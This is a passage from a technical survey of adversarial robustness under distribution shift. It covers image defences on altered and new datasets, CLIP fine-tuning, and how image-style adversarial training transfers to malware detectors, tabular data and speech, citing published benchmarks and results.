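The data a classifier receives change once it is in use. A hospital buys a new scanner, photographers work in different light, and malware changes from month to month. The designer can retrain on the new data with the same method or keep using the trained model. Robustness can fall in both cases, for different reasons. Most of the experiments below keep the type of attack and the perturbation budget fixed, so only the data differ.

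### Adversarial training on altered images

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel statistics of CIFAR-10 without changing what the pictures show. One of their alterations, saturation, pushes each colour value $x$ (between 0 and 1) away from the middle:

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

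At level $p = 2$, the image is unchanged. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.28 and 0.72 at level 4, and 0.09 and 0.91 at level 16. At an infinite level, every value becomes 0 or 1. For each version of the dataset, the researchers trained one network normally and another adversarially, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and tested both on images altered in the same way.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
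|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (values drawn towards the middle) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Up to level 16, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by only about two points, so the pictures remained nearly as easy to classify. Yet the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy almost doubled, peaking at about 80%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. The training method, network design and budget were the same throughout.

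Handwritten digits gave a similar result in the other direction. Most pixels in MNIST are already close to black or white, and smoothing the images makes them less so. Robust accuracy fell from 98.1% on fully black-and-white digits to 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on the smoothest version, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.3%. The gap was even larger for a certified defence. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 3.00% on the black-and-white digits and at most 37.70% on the originals.

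Part of the explanation is that if every pixel is 0 or 1 and an attacker can change it by at most 0.3, rounding each pixel to the nearest whole number recovers the original image exactly. A network that learns to round is then as accurate under attack as it is on clean images. Tramèr and Boneh's networks learned this kind of threshold on ordinary digits. The robustness is real, but it is little evidence that a defence will work on photographs, where much of the detail is in pixel values between 0 and 1.

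Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that saturated values lie near the ends of the permitted range, which leaves an attacker less room to change them. Letting the attacker go outside the range lowered robust accuracy at infinite saturation only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The second was that saturation moves images of different classes further apart. To test this, the researchers shrank the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until the average distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. The results still differed, with networks keeping their answers under attack on 94.9% of the original digits, 98.5% of the black-and-white ones and 89.6% of the smoothed ones. Rounding would explain the black-and-white result, because the two pixel values after shrinking were 0.105 and 0.895, both more than 0.3 from the middle.

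They also give a mathematical example of how much the form of the data can matter. Suppose an input consists of $d$ independent numbers, each drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether the first number exceeds 1/2. A perfect classifier uses only that number. An attacker who may change every number by up to $\epsilon$ succeeds only if the first number lies within $\epsilon$ of 1/2, so the error rate under attack is $2\epsilon$.

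Now rearrange the inputs, without losing any information, so that the label depends on whether the average of all $d$ numbers exceeds 1/2. A perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker can push every number in the same direction. The error rate under attack is then at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the perfect classifier's error rate under attack is 6.3% in the first version and at least 91.7% in the second. The second figure is a cautious bound, because the sum of the numbers has a standard deviation of 16 and the attacker can move it by about 96, enough to make the classifier wrong on nearly every input. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be wrong only half the time, so in the second version perfect clean accuracy is incompatible with good robustness.

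Real datasets differ in such ways unintentionally. When Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened the CIFAR-10 photographs, as a different exposure would, ordinary accuracy hardly changed but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied widely. They also compared small pictures of clothing with versions that showed only the outlines. The outlines were harder to classify (88.3% ordinary accuracy, compared with 92.7%) but much easier to defend (86.6% robust accuracy, compared with 65.3%). A method's score on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, even after retraining.

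### Trained networks on new photographs

A designer who doesn't retrain the network faces a further problem, because it has learned to resist attacks on images unlike the ones it now receives. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured this for 706 networks, all trained to resist attacks in a single norm. Of these, 187 came from RobustBench or other published work, and the rest were trained for the study.

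Their benchmark has 23 changes of data. Eight are alternative collections of images with the same classes, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The other 15 are simulated corruptions, such as blur, fog, noise and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The attacker uses the norm and budget that the network was trained against. Running AutoAttack on every combination would have been too slow, so the researchers used an attack about 32 times faster that gave similar results.

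They also tested the networks on ordinary test images under six attacks not used in training. Two are L-infinity and L2 attacks with different budgets from those used in training. Two are limited by a learned measure of how similar two images look to people, one changes the colours, and one shifts pixels slightly. The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training data and attack | New data | New attacks | Average of the two |
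|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The 42-point fall is partly due to the choice of budgets. One of the new attacks on the L2 networks was an L-infinity attack of 8/255, which permits L2 changes well beyond the budget those networks were trained with. The choice of budgets does not affect the falls on new data, since the budget stayed the same.

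The CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on new data and to 35.8% under new attacks. Its clean accuracy on the new data also fell, from 93.2% to 76.0%, and an image misclassified without an attack can't count as robust. On the original test set, the network resisted attack on about 76% of the images it classified correctly. If that share had held on the new data, its robust accuracy would have been about 58%. So roughly half of the 26-point fall reflects lower clean accuracy, and the rest reflects lower robustness on images the network still classified correctly.

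Some changes did much more harm than others. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by an average of 30 points in fog and 32 points when the contrast changed. Both corruptions can squeeze brightness values together while the attacker's budget stays the same, and the results of Ding and colleagues suggest that this would make the images harder to defend even after retraining. Noise usually did less harm, but one network lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9. That network dropped from 22nd place on the original data to 57th in the combined ranking.

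For most changes of data, robust accuracy on the new images rose in a nearly straight line with robust accuracy on the old ones. The line usually explained more than 90% of the variation between networks. According to the OODRobustBench website, this could not be assumed from the fact that clean accuracy follows such lines, because accuracy and robustness often trade off against each other. For most changes, a designer can therefore expect the more robust of two networks to remain so on new data. The line was less reliable for fog, contrast, noise and the more unusual image collections.

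The slope of the line is less encouraging. Between the weakest and the strongest of the published CIFAR-10 networks that Li and colleagues list, each extra point of robust accuracy on the original test set went with about 0.7 points on new data and 0.4 points under new attacks. For ImageNet photographs in fog, the slope was only about 0.1. The researchers extended the lines to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on its original test set:

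$$\text{predicted ceiling} = \text{slope} \times 100 + \text{intercept}.$$

On new data, the ceiling was 66% for CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks, 71% for those trained against L2 attacks, and 43% for ImageNet. Under new attacks, the ceilings were 52%, 35% and 52%. These figures extrapolate far beyond any existing network and assume that future methods resemble current ones. Some of the lines for new attacks also fit poorly. On CIFAR-10, robustness to L-infinity attacks had almost no relation to robustness against shifted pixels or one of the two perceptual attacks.

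A few networks did better than the lines predicted. One that ranked 70th on the original data came third overall because it kept 46.2% accuracy under the new attacks, more than ten points above the leader. Li and colleagues did not examine such outliers individually, so gradient masking remains a possible explanation. More training data and newer network designs also helped, but methods designed only for natural changes in images did not. The network then leading RobustBench's separate ranking for corrupted images had 83.5% accuracy on the new data without an attack, but 0.5% under attack.

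RobustBench's best scores have risen since, and by early 2025 the strongest CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracies in the low to mid 70s against L-infinity changes of 8/255. These scores are still measured on the standard test images, with the same norm used in training. If the earlier trend holds, a four-point gain on those images would mean a gain of roughly three points on new data.

### Purifiers moved between datasets

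One can also train a purifier on one collection of images and use it on another, as Chen and Lu (2025) did with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*. DiffPure, the best known of the purifiers they tested, uses a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into images step by step. DiffPure adds some noise to the input to drown out the attack, then removes the noise. Two others, DISCO and the researchers' own MAEP, learn directly to turn attacked images back into the originals.

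| Purifier | Test images | Robust accuracy, trained on the same dataset | Robust accuracy, trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 40.0% |
| DISCO | CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| DISCO | CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| MAEP | CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 84.7% |
| MAEP | CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 68.8% |

When DiffPure moves from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, robust accuracy falls from 89.5% to 40.0%. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so some of this fall would happen with any purifier. To separate the two causes, write $R_{A \to B}$ for the robust accuracy of a defence trained on dataset $A$ and tested on dataset $B$. Then

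$$R_{A \to A} - R_{A \to B} = \underbrace{(R_{A \to A} - R_{B \to B})}_{\text{difficulty of } B} + \underbrace{(R_{B \to B} - R_{A \to B})}_{\text{cost of the mismatch}}.$$

DiffPure loses 49.5 points in this move, 28.3 because the dataset is harder and 21.2 because of the mismatch. In the opposite direction, it still loses 20.5 points to the mismatch even though the new dataset is easier, so the harder dataset alone doesn't explain its loss. The other two purifiers lose at most 8 points to the mismatch, and DISCO does slightly better on CIFAR-10 when trained on CIFAR-100 than when trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

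Chen and Lu argue that a diffusion model pulls every image towards its training data, which may remove details that the classifier needs. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP on recoloured ImageNet photographs. It fits the CIFAR results less well, because if the mismatched DiffPure were damaging unfamiliar images, clean accuracy should have fallen too. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 89.6% to 94.5%, almost the same as with no purifier. Perhaps DiffPure was changing the images too little to remove the attack.

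The figures also come from an easy test. The attacker targeted only the classifier, and many purifiers that passed such tests have failed against adaptive attacks, which take the purifier into account. On CIFAR-100, DISCO and MAEP gave higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones. They had learned to undo a particular kind of attack, and an attacker who knew about them would have no reason to use that kind. The same caution applies to the most striking transfer in the study, from CIFAR-10's tiny pictures to full-size ImageNet photographs. MAEP trained on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 70.6% on ImageNet, only 3.3 points lower than when it was trained on ImageNet itself.

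### Protection in unseen domains

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) reports a more hopeful result, that robustness does carry over to kinds of image a network was not trained on. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on several kinds of image at once, using both unaltered and attacked versions. In the PACS collection, for example, the network might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches of the same kinds of object. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

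They also tried a medical task, deciding whether a tissue image contains a tumour. They trained the network on images from four hospitals and tested it on images from a fifth. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack, first for familiar kinds of image and then for the unseen kind.

| Collection | Robust accuracy, familiar images | Robust accuracy, unseen kind | Clean accuracy, unseen kind | Share that resisted attack |
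|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 76.0% | 56.7% | 75.3% | 82%, then 75% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 52.3% | 34.0% | 52.2% | 73%, then 65% |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 58.8% | 47.1% | 69.2% | 74%, then 68% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 52.9% | 4.0% | 27.5% | 74%, then 14% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue from hospitals) | 83.3% | 61.0% | 91.4% | 87%, then 67% |

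Networks without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of less than 1% on every unseen kind of image, so the protection from adversarial training clearly carried over to most of them. On the first three collections, most of the fall in robust accuracy came from mistakes the networks made even without an attack. Almost no protection remained on the wildlife-camera images.

Clean accuracy at the new hospital was only four points lower than at the old ones, but robust accuracy was 22 points lower. A hospital that checked the network only on its own unaltered images would miss the loss of robustness.

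Certified robustness also carried over in part. With randomised smoothing on PACS, the average certified radius fell by only about 6% on the unseen kind of image. Certified accuracy fell about four times as much at the new hospital as on PACS. Harmful changes were also hard to predict. A standard statistical measure of the visual difference between two sets of images did not match the loss of robustness. Photographs differed most from the other PACS images by this measure, yet kept the most certified robustness.

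These results seem to contradict the large falls in OODRobustBench, but the two studies mainly differ in what they compare. Alhamoud and colleagues emphasise that a defended network does far better on new data than an undefended one, while Li and colleagues emphasise that it does much worse on new data than on its original data. Applying both comparisons to the same results removes most of the disagreement.

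| Defence and change of data | Gain over no defence | Fall from the old data | Cost of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading CIFAR-10 network, new data (Li and colleagues) | about 44 points | 26 points | not measured |
| PACS, unseen kind of image (Alhamoud and colleagues) | 56 points | 19 points | not measured |
| Tissue images, new hospital (Alhamoud and colleagues) | 61 points | 22 points | not measured |
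| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (Chen and Lu) | 40 points | 49 points | 21 points |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (Chen and Lu) | 69 points | a rise of 8 points | 20 points |

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 24 points across the five collections that Alhamoud and colleagues used, within the range of 18 to 27 points that Li and colleagues found for new data. The two results are only roughly comparable, because Alhamoud and colleagues used a smaller budget and trained on several kinds of image. But both studies found that defences keep a substantial part of their protection while also losing a substantial part.

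The last row shows why the fall in robust accuracy can mislead on its own. DiffPure's robust accuracy rose when it moved to the easier dataset, but a purifier trained for that dataset would have done 20 points better. That gap is the more useful figure for a designer deciding whether to retrain. Measuring it requires training a second defence on the new data, which neither Li and colleagues nor Alhamoud and colleagues did, so some of the falls they report may come from data that are harder to defend, like the smoothed digits.

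### Pretrained networks and CLIP

Studies of fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a network trained on a large dataset to a smaller task, measure transfer differently. Alhamoud and colleagues cite 2020 work by Salman and colleagues, who found that adversarially pretrained networks reached higher accuracy on the new task than ordinary ones, possibly because adversarial training makes networks rely more on shapes and less on textures. That accuracy was measured on unaltered images, so it doesn't show that the networks resist attacks. The benefit also seems to depend on fine-tuning. When Alhamoud and colleagues tested networks that had never trained on the new kind of image, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on it, from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS and from 44.1% to 27.5% for the wildlife cameras.

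CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, lets researchers test a defence on many datasets without fine-tuning for each. It classifies an image by comparing it with a description of each class, such as "This is a photo of a cat", and picking the closest. Researchers fine-tune CLIP on attacked images from one dataset and then test how well it resists attacks on images from others, which they call zero-shot robustness.

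*TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with an L-infinity budget of only 1/255. The method pushes the representations of different classes further apart while trying to preserve the relations in meaning that CLIP has already learned. The paper tested the model on 14 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet. At the training budget, the model's average accuracy under attack was 32.7%, compared with 8.4% for the original CLIP. Without Tiny-ImageNet, the model's average was 30.8%. At eight times the training budget, its average over all 14 datasets was 21.7%, compared with 11.7% for the best earlier method tested. Average clean accuracy fell from 67.8% to 59.3%.

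Accuracy varied widely around this average. At 1/255, the model's accuracy under attack was 79.6% on a set of photographs in ten broad classes, 6.8% on models of car and 0.6% on types of aircraft. Small changes to an image presumably do most damage when the classes differ in small details, as types of aircraft do. However, CLIP's accuracy on aircraft was only about 8% even without an attack.

The attack in these tests appears to have been weak. The original CLIP's accuracy on pictures of food rose from 4.0% at a budget of 1/255 to 10.1% at 8/255. A larger budget can't make a model more robust, so the search must have missed available attacks. The defended model's figures are therefore probably too high as well, particularly at 8/255.

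In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several ImageNet-fine-tuned versions of CLIP on 16 datasets, with an attack budget of 4/255. The original CLIP had an average accuracy of 69.8% without an attack and 0.0% under attack. FARE, an established fine-tuning method, gave 56.2% without an attack and 52.8% under attack. The researchers' own method leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. It blurs the image slightly and mixes a fixed pattern, learned from 2,000 attacked images, into the output of the first attention block, the part of a transformer that relates different patches of the image. They report 67.0% accuracy without an attack and 57.2% under attack.

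These robust accuracies are also best read as upper bounds. It would be surprising if an attack that reduces CLIP's accuracy to zero lowered a fine-tuned version's by only three or four points. The reported AutoAttack figures match those for just one of its four attacks. A simpler gradient attack with the same budget did better than AutoAttack against the researchers' own method, lowering its average accuracy to 53.5%.

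To find where the protection sits, Nie and colleagues replaced parts of the original CLIP, from the input onwards, with those of a version fine-tuned by FARE. On a collection of photographs in 256 classes, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention block as well raised it to 80.7%, close to the highest accuracy that any further replacement achieved. The new first layer responded less to fine patterns and more to coarse ones, so it worked partly as a filter.

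When the deeper layers were replaced, robustness held up on ImageNet, which FARE had used for fine-tuning, but both clean accuracy and robustness gradually declined on flower photographs it had not used. The deeper layers combine simple patterns into meaningful objects, and fine-tuning had apparently fitted them too closely to ImageNet. If so, a developer might keep more protection on new data by changing only the early layers. The attacks were weak, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but this is less likely to explain why the results on the two datasets differed.

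An early filter of this kind can help with many sorts of photograph because their meaning usually depends more on coarse shapes than on faint pixel patterns. A program file has no such division, since changing a single byte can alter what the program does.

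## What happens when image defences are moved to malware, tables, graphs, speech and games?

In image classification, adversarial training is one of the few defences to have held up against adaptive attacks, and its min-max objective is not specific to images. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) was an early attempt to apply the same objective to malware detectors whose inputs are ones and zeros, typically recording whether a program calls particular operating system functions. The objective is easy to reuse, but the procedure for solving it relies on properties of photographs that programs lack.

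### Adversarial training for Windows programs, step by step

Suppose a designer wants to train a detector of malicious Windows programs with the CIFAR-10 procedure, which changes each input in small steps that raise the loss, within a fixed limit on how far the input can change. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) describes each program by 24,222 numbers, which cover the libraries and functions it imports, the sections of its file and how often each byte value occurs.

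The designer first has to limit how much an attacker may change the input. A limit such as 8/255 per pixel leaves a photograph's meaning intact, but the size of a change to a program is a poor guide to its effect. Altering a single byte can make a program crash, while adding a large block of unused data may not affect what it does. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes an early attack that added an unused section to the file, which the Windows format allows, and made all its changes there. Any fixed limit will therefore exclude some large changes that preserve the program's behaviour and allow some small ones that break it.

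Next, the procedure shifts every number a little. Pixels can change independently, but many of the numbers that describe a program depend on one another. For example, if the program imports more functions, the total number of imports must rise too. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack on these numbers, none of the altered inputs satisfied the rules that every real program obeys.

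The gradient is also less useful. An attacker can use it to find which numbers to raise, but not how to rewrite the program so that exactly those numbers rise. Some detectors, such as random forests, have no gradient.

The altered input must also remain valid. An image stays valid as long as each value is between 0 and 255. For malware, someone has to run the altered program in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to see whether it still works. Dyrmishi and colleagues used an attack called AIMED, which modifies real programs and tests them this way. It took an average of 45.3 seconds per program, compared with 0.002 seconds for the gradient attack. With 10,000 malicious programs and 30 passes through the data, generating the attacks one at a time would take 157 days with AIMED and ten minutes with the gradient attack.

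Malware changes from month to month, whereas CIFAR-10 photographs stay the same from one training run to the next. In the 2024 Windows malware collection used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), between 27% and 50% of the malware families seen in a given month had not appeared in the month before.

A defence that works on photographs can fail elsewhere for different reasons. Sometimes it can't be applied because one of its steps has no counterpart in the new application. Sometimes it runs but trains the model on changes that attackers don't make. In other cases, nobody has tested it against a suitable attack, so we don't know whether it works.

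### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of the gap between a program and the numbers a detector reads. Let $z$ be a real object, such as a phone app, and let $\varphi$ be the function that turns it into a list of numbers $x = \varphi(z)$. The objects make up the problem space and the lists of numbers make up the feature space. An attacker who wants to change the numbers by $\delta^*$ has to apply some sequence of modifications $T$ to the object, and the result is usually

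$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta .$$

The extra term $\eta$ stands for side effects. For instance, an attacker who adds a call to a harmless-looking function must also add code that prepares its inputs, and that code changes other features. These side effects may help or hinder the attack, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

The modifications must also meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make them automatically, the modified object must still function as intended and look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the attack must still work after routine processing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

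Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if there is a successful change in feature space that obeys the same constraints. Such a change doesn't guarantee a real attack, because the attacker may have no way to produce it. The guarantee does hold if the attacker can set every feature at will, as with the pixels of an image.

This gives a simple test of whether an image-style defence should carry over. Let $R(z)$ be the set of all feature lists that an attacker can reach by valid modifications. If a detector gives the right answer everywhere within its training budget, and

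$$R(z) \subseteq \{x + \delta : \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon\},$$

then it is also safe from every real attack. It doesn't matter that most of the changes within the budget are impossible, although defending against them may cost some clean accuracy. If the real attacks lie outside the budget, the guarantee disappears.

Pierazzi and colleagues showed how this can happen with DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, and a hardened version called Sec-SVM. Both are linear classifiers, but Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly over the features, so an attacker has to change more features. They cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplanted them into malicious ones. They put each piece behind a condition that is always false, so the new code never runs, but software can't easily tell that the condition is always false.

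Excluding apps on which the transplanting software crashed, every malicious app evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but this took little extra effort because one transplanted piece of code changes many features at once. The injection took less than 100 seconds in most cases. Even before any attack, Sec-SVM detected less malware than DREBIN, catching 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps compared with DREBIN's 5,330. The problem is that the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Neither detector is a deep network, but deep detectors can have the same problem.

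### Training on changes that no attacker could make

Realistic attacks are slow to generate, so Dyrmishi and colleagues tested in three domains whether training on faster, unrealistic attacks also protects models against realistic ones. The table shows the models' accuracy under a realistic attack after ordinary training, training on an unrealistic attack, and training on the realistic attack itself.

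| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

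For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, and the unrealistic one replaced single characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful character attacks but only 7.3% of the successful TextFooler ones. Training on misspellings gave between an eighth and a third of the gain from training on TextFooler, and generating four times as many misspellings didn't help further.

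Protection did carry over between realistic attacks. Training on examples from TextFooler, a synonym attack, raised accuracy on film reviews under PWWS, another synonym attack, from 12.2% to 27.5%. But even the best of these text classifiers misclassified most attacked inputs.

The detectors in this test looked for traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, in summaries of network activity. The realistic attack, FENCE, kept quantities such as packets and bytes consistent with one another. The unrealistic gradient attack ignored such rules and never produced valid traffic, yet training on it fully protected the detector against FENCE. Both attacks pushed the features in nearly the same direction and relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training the detector to resist changes to that feature was apparently enough.

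These results are less impressive than they look. Even without an attack, the detector for the Rbot botnet ranked a random botnet sample above a random normal one only 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A defence that works because an attack depends on one feature might fail against an attack that uses others.

For malware, training on unrealistic attacks achieved almost nothing. It made no difference whether the attack ignored the rules that link the features or obeyed them, and raising the number of training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 had no effect either. To explain this, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how far each attack moved a program with the distance to the nearest harmless program that the detector classified correctly:

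$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\text{distance from the original to the altered program}}{\text{distance from the original to the nearest harmless program}} .$$

The average was 42 for AIMED and no more than 0.02 for the unrealistic attacks, which also pushed in a different direction. The real attacks were therefore far outside the region the detector had trained on.

This test has limits too. The malware detector was a random forest, so the researchers had to compute the gradient attack on a separate neural network. They also retrained the detector on a fixed set of altered programs, whereas adversarial training generates new ones as the model changes. Because the unrealistic changes were so small, we can't tell from this experiment whether much larger ones would have worked.

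But other malware studies had similar results. In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), gradient-based adversarial training also did little against attacks that modify real programs, while training on these modified programs made an easily evaded detector fully robust. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared several defences and found that only adversarial training gave significant robustness, working best against the attacks used in training. Distillation, which trains one network on the output probabilities of another, barely helped and made some attacks more effective.

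### A detector that adapts to new malware

Li, Akil and Bertino transfer an image defence most directly. Their malware detector, AdvDA, turns each program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18 network pretrained on photographs, so it can use standard adversarial training without redesign.

AdvDA is also built for changing data. It trains on older labelled programs together with 500 recent ones and learns features whose distribution is similar in both groups. The researchers used malware from March to May 2024 as the older data. For each of five monthly windows, they updated the detector with samples from one month and tested it on malware from the next.

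The study compared nine configurations. One had no defence, and six used image-style adversarial training with different budgets and different treatments of the older data. The remaining two trained on real programs altered by MalGuise, an attack that redirects a program's function calls through a new section of the file, where it adds instructions that have no effect. MalGuise has no access to the detector's weights, but uses the detector's score to search for the best calls to redirect.

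The table shows results for five of the nine, averaged over the five windows and three detection thresholds. The two attack columns give the share of malware that evaded detection.

| Trained against | Pixel attack of 8/255 | MalGuise | Malware detected without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Pixel changes of 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Pixel changes of 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
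| MalGuise, recent programs only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and recent programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Adversarial training on pixels protected the detector from pixel attacks within the training budget, as it does for photographs, but it gave no reliable protection from MalGuise. The small differences in the MalGuise column are well within the variation between months, which had a standard deviation of about 9 points for the undefended detector. Training on MalGuise gave no protection from pixel attacks.

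The failure against MalGuise matters much more because MalGuise's altered programs still run, which a pixel attack can't guarantee. The image defence succeeded by its own measure but protected against the wrong changes. At the larger budget, it also lowered the detection rate for ordinary malware by 13 percentage points.

MalGuise succeeded against the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time, compared with more than 90% against MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that a network trained on photographs responds mainly to overall structure and largely ignores small local changes. If so, representing programs as images gave more protection than the defence from image research did. The 12.9% may be too low, though, because the researchers attacked only malware that all nine detectors had caught. These were the most obvious cases, and each test included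 between 54 and 541 of them.

The changing data had a different effect on each defence. A detector trained on attacked versions of only the recent programs let through 28.6% of pixel attacks of 2/255. Adding attacked versions of the older programs reduced this to 3.2%. Against MalGuise, adding the older programs reduced evasion only from 5.1% to 3.2%, but more than halved the share of ordinary malware detected. It also increased the time for each monthly update from 0.76 hours to 18.4. The researchers think this is because MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so the detector learns little about new malware from attacked versions of old malware.

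The detectors trained on MalGuise also faced only MalGuise in the realistic part of the test. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) cites earlier work in which training on several attacks at once made a malware detector that reads raw bytes much more robust. Li and colleagues add that such training worked against three older attacks, and that newer attacks such as MalGuise then targeted the structure of the program's code.

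### Tables, and when constraints help the defender

Banks, hospitals and network operators often store data in tables, where each row is a case and each column a feature. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested five network designs on five tasks that use such data. Its attack counts as successful only if the altered row obeys all the rules for its dataset. The attack combines a genetic algorithm with a gradient search that penalises breaking those rules. The table shows robust accuracy for two of the designs, TabTransformer and STG.

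| Task | TabTransformer, ordinary training | TabTransformer, adversarial training | STG, ordinary training | STG, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | 8.9% | 56.7% | 58.0% | 90.0% |
| Loan applications | 7.9% | 70.3% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| Survival in intensive care | 45.9% | 65.1% | 50.3% | 45.2% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Windows malware | 94.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

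Adversarial training often carried over very well. Simonetto and colleagues write that it improved robustness in every case, but their results include clear exceptions. On loan applications, it damaged two of the models, reducing accuracy on unaltered rows from 66.4% to 15.6% for STG and from 67.4% to zero for TabNet.

A score of zero on a yes-or-no question would be hard to get if both classes were counted, so the figures appear to cover only the class an attacker wants to disguise, such as phishing links. If so, a model could raise its score by flagging more inputs of both classes, which may partly explain some of the gains.

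CutMix, a technique for varying training images by pasting a patch of one picture into another, also proved useful for tables. Simonetto and colleagues mixed half the features of one row with half those of another row from the same class. Combined with adversarial training, this was often, though not always, the best of the six methods they tried, ahead of generative models designed for tables.

Every malware detector in the benchmark was robust even with ordinary training, apparently because the constraints on valid programs protect the defender. Each constraint involves most of the 24,222 features, so the attack struggled to find a change that satisfied them all. If an attacker really can't make such a change, the model's sensitivity to it does no harm.

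But the constraints may only have kept this particular search from finding attacks. On the same kind of data, AIMED reduced the accuracy of a random forest to 76.3% by modifying programs directly. The models differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that rules that are hard to satisfy can keep a tester from finding attacks, much as gradient masking does. The botnet data, with 360 rules, are another reason for caution, because TabTransformer and STG were robust there without special training but TabNet's robust accuracy was 0.0%.

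Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints and robustness to attacks that satisfy them. A designer who used only the simpler, unconstrained test could therefore choose the wrong model.

Attackers in some domains also face fewer constraints than one might expect. Some malware generates large numbers of internet addresses to contact its operators, and classifiers try to recognise these by their spelling. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* points out that an altered address must be valid but need not keep any meaning, because users never see it. An attacker who alters a film review has to keep it readable, so a defence that depends on this limit would rest on a false assumption if applied to these addresses.

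### A check that only speech allows

Speech offers the defender something that a single photograph does not, because a recording unfolds in time and the recogniser transcribes it as a sequence. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) uses this to detect attacks:

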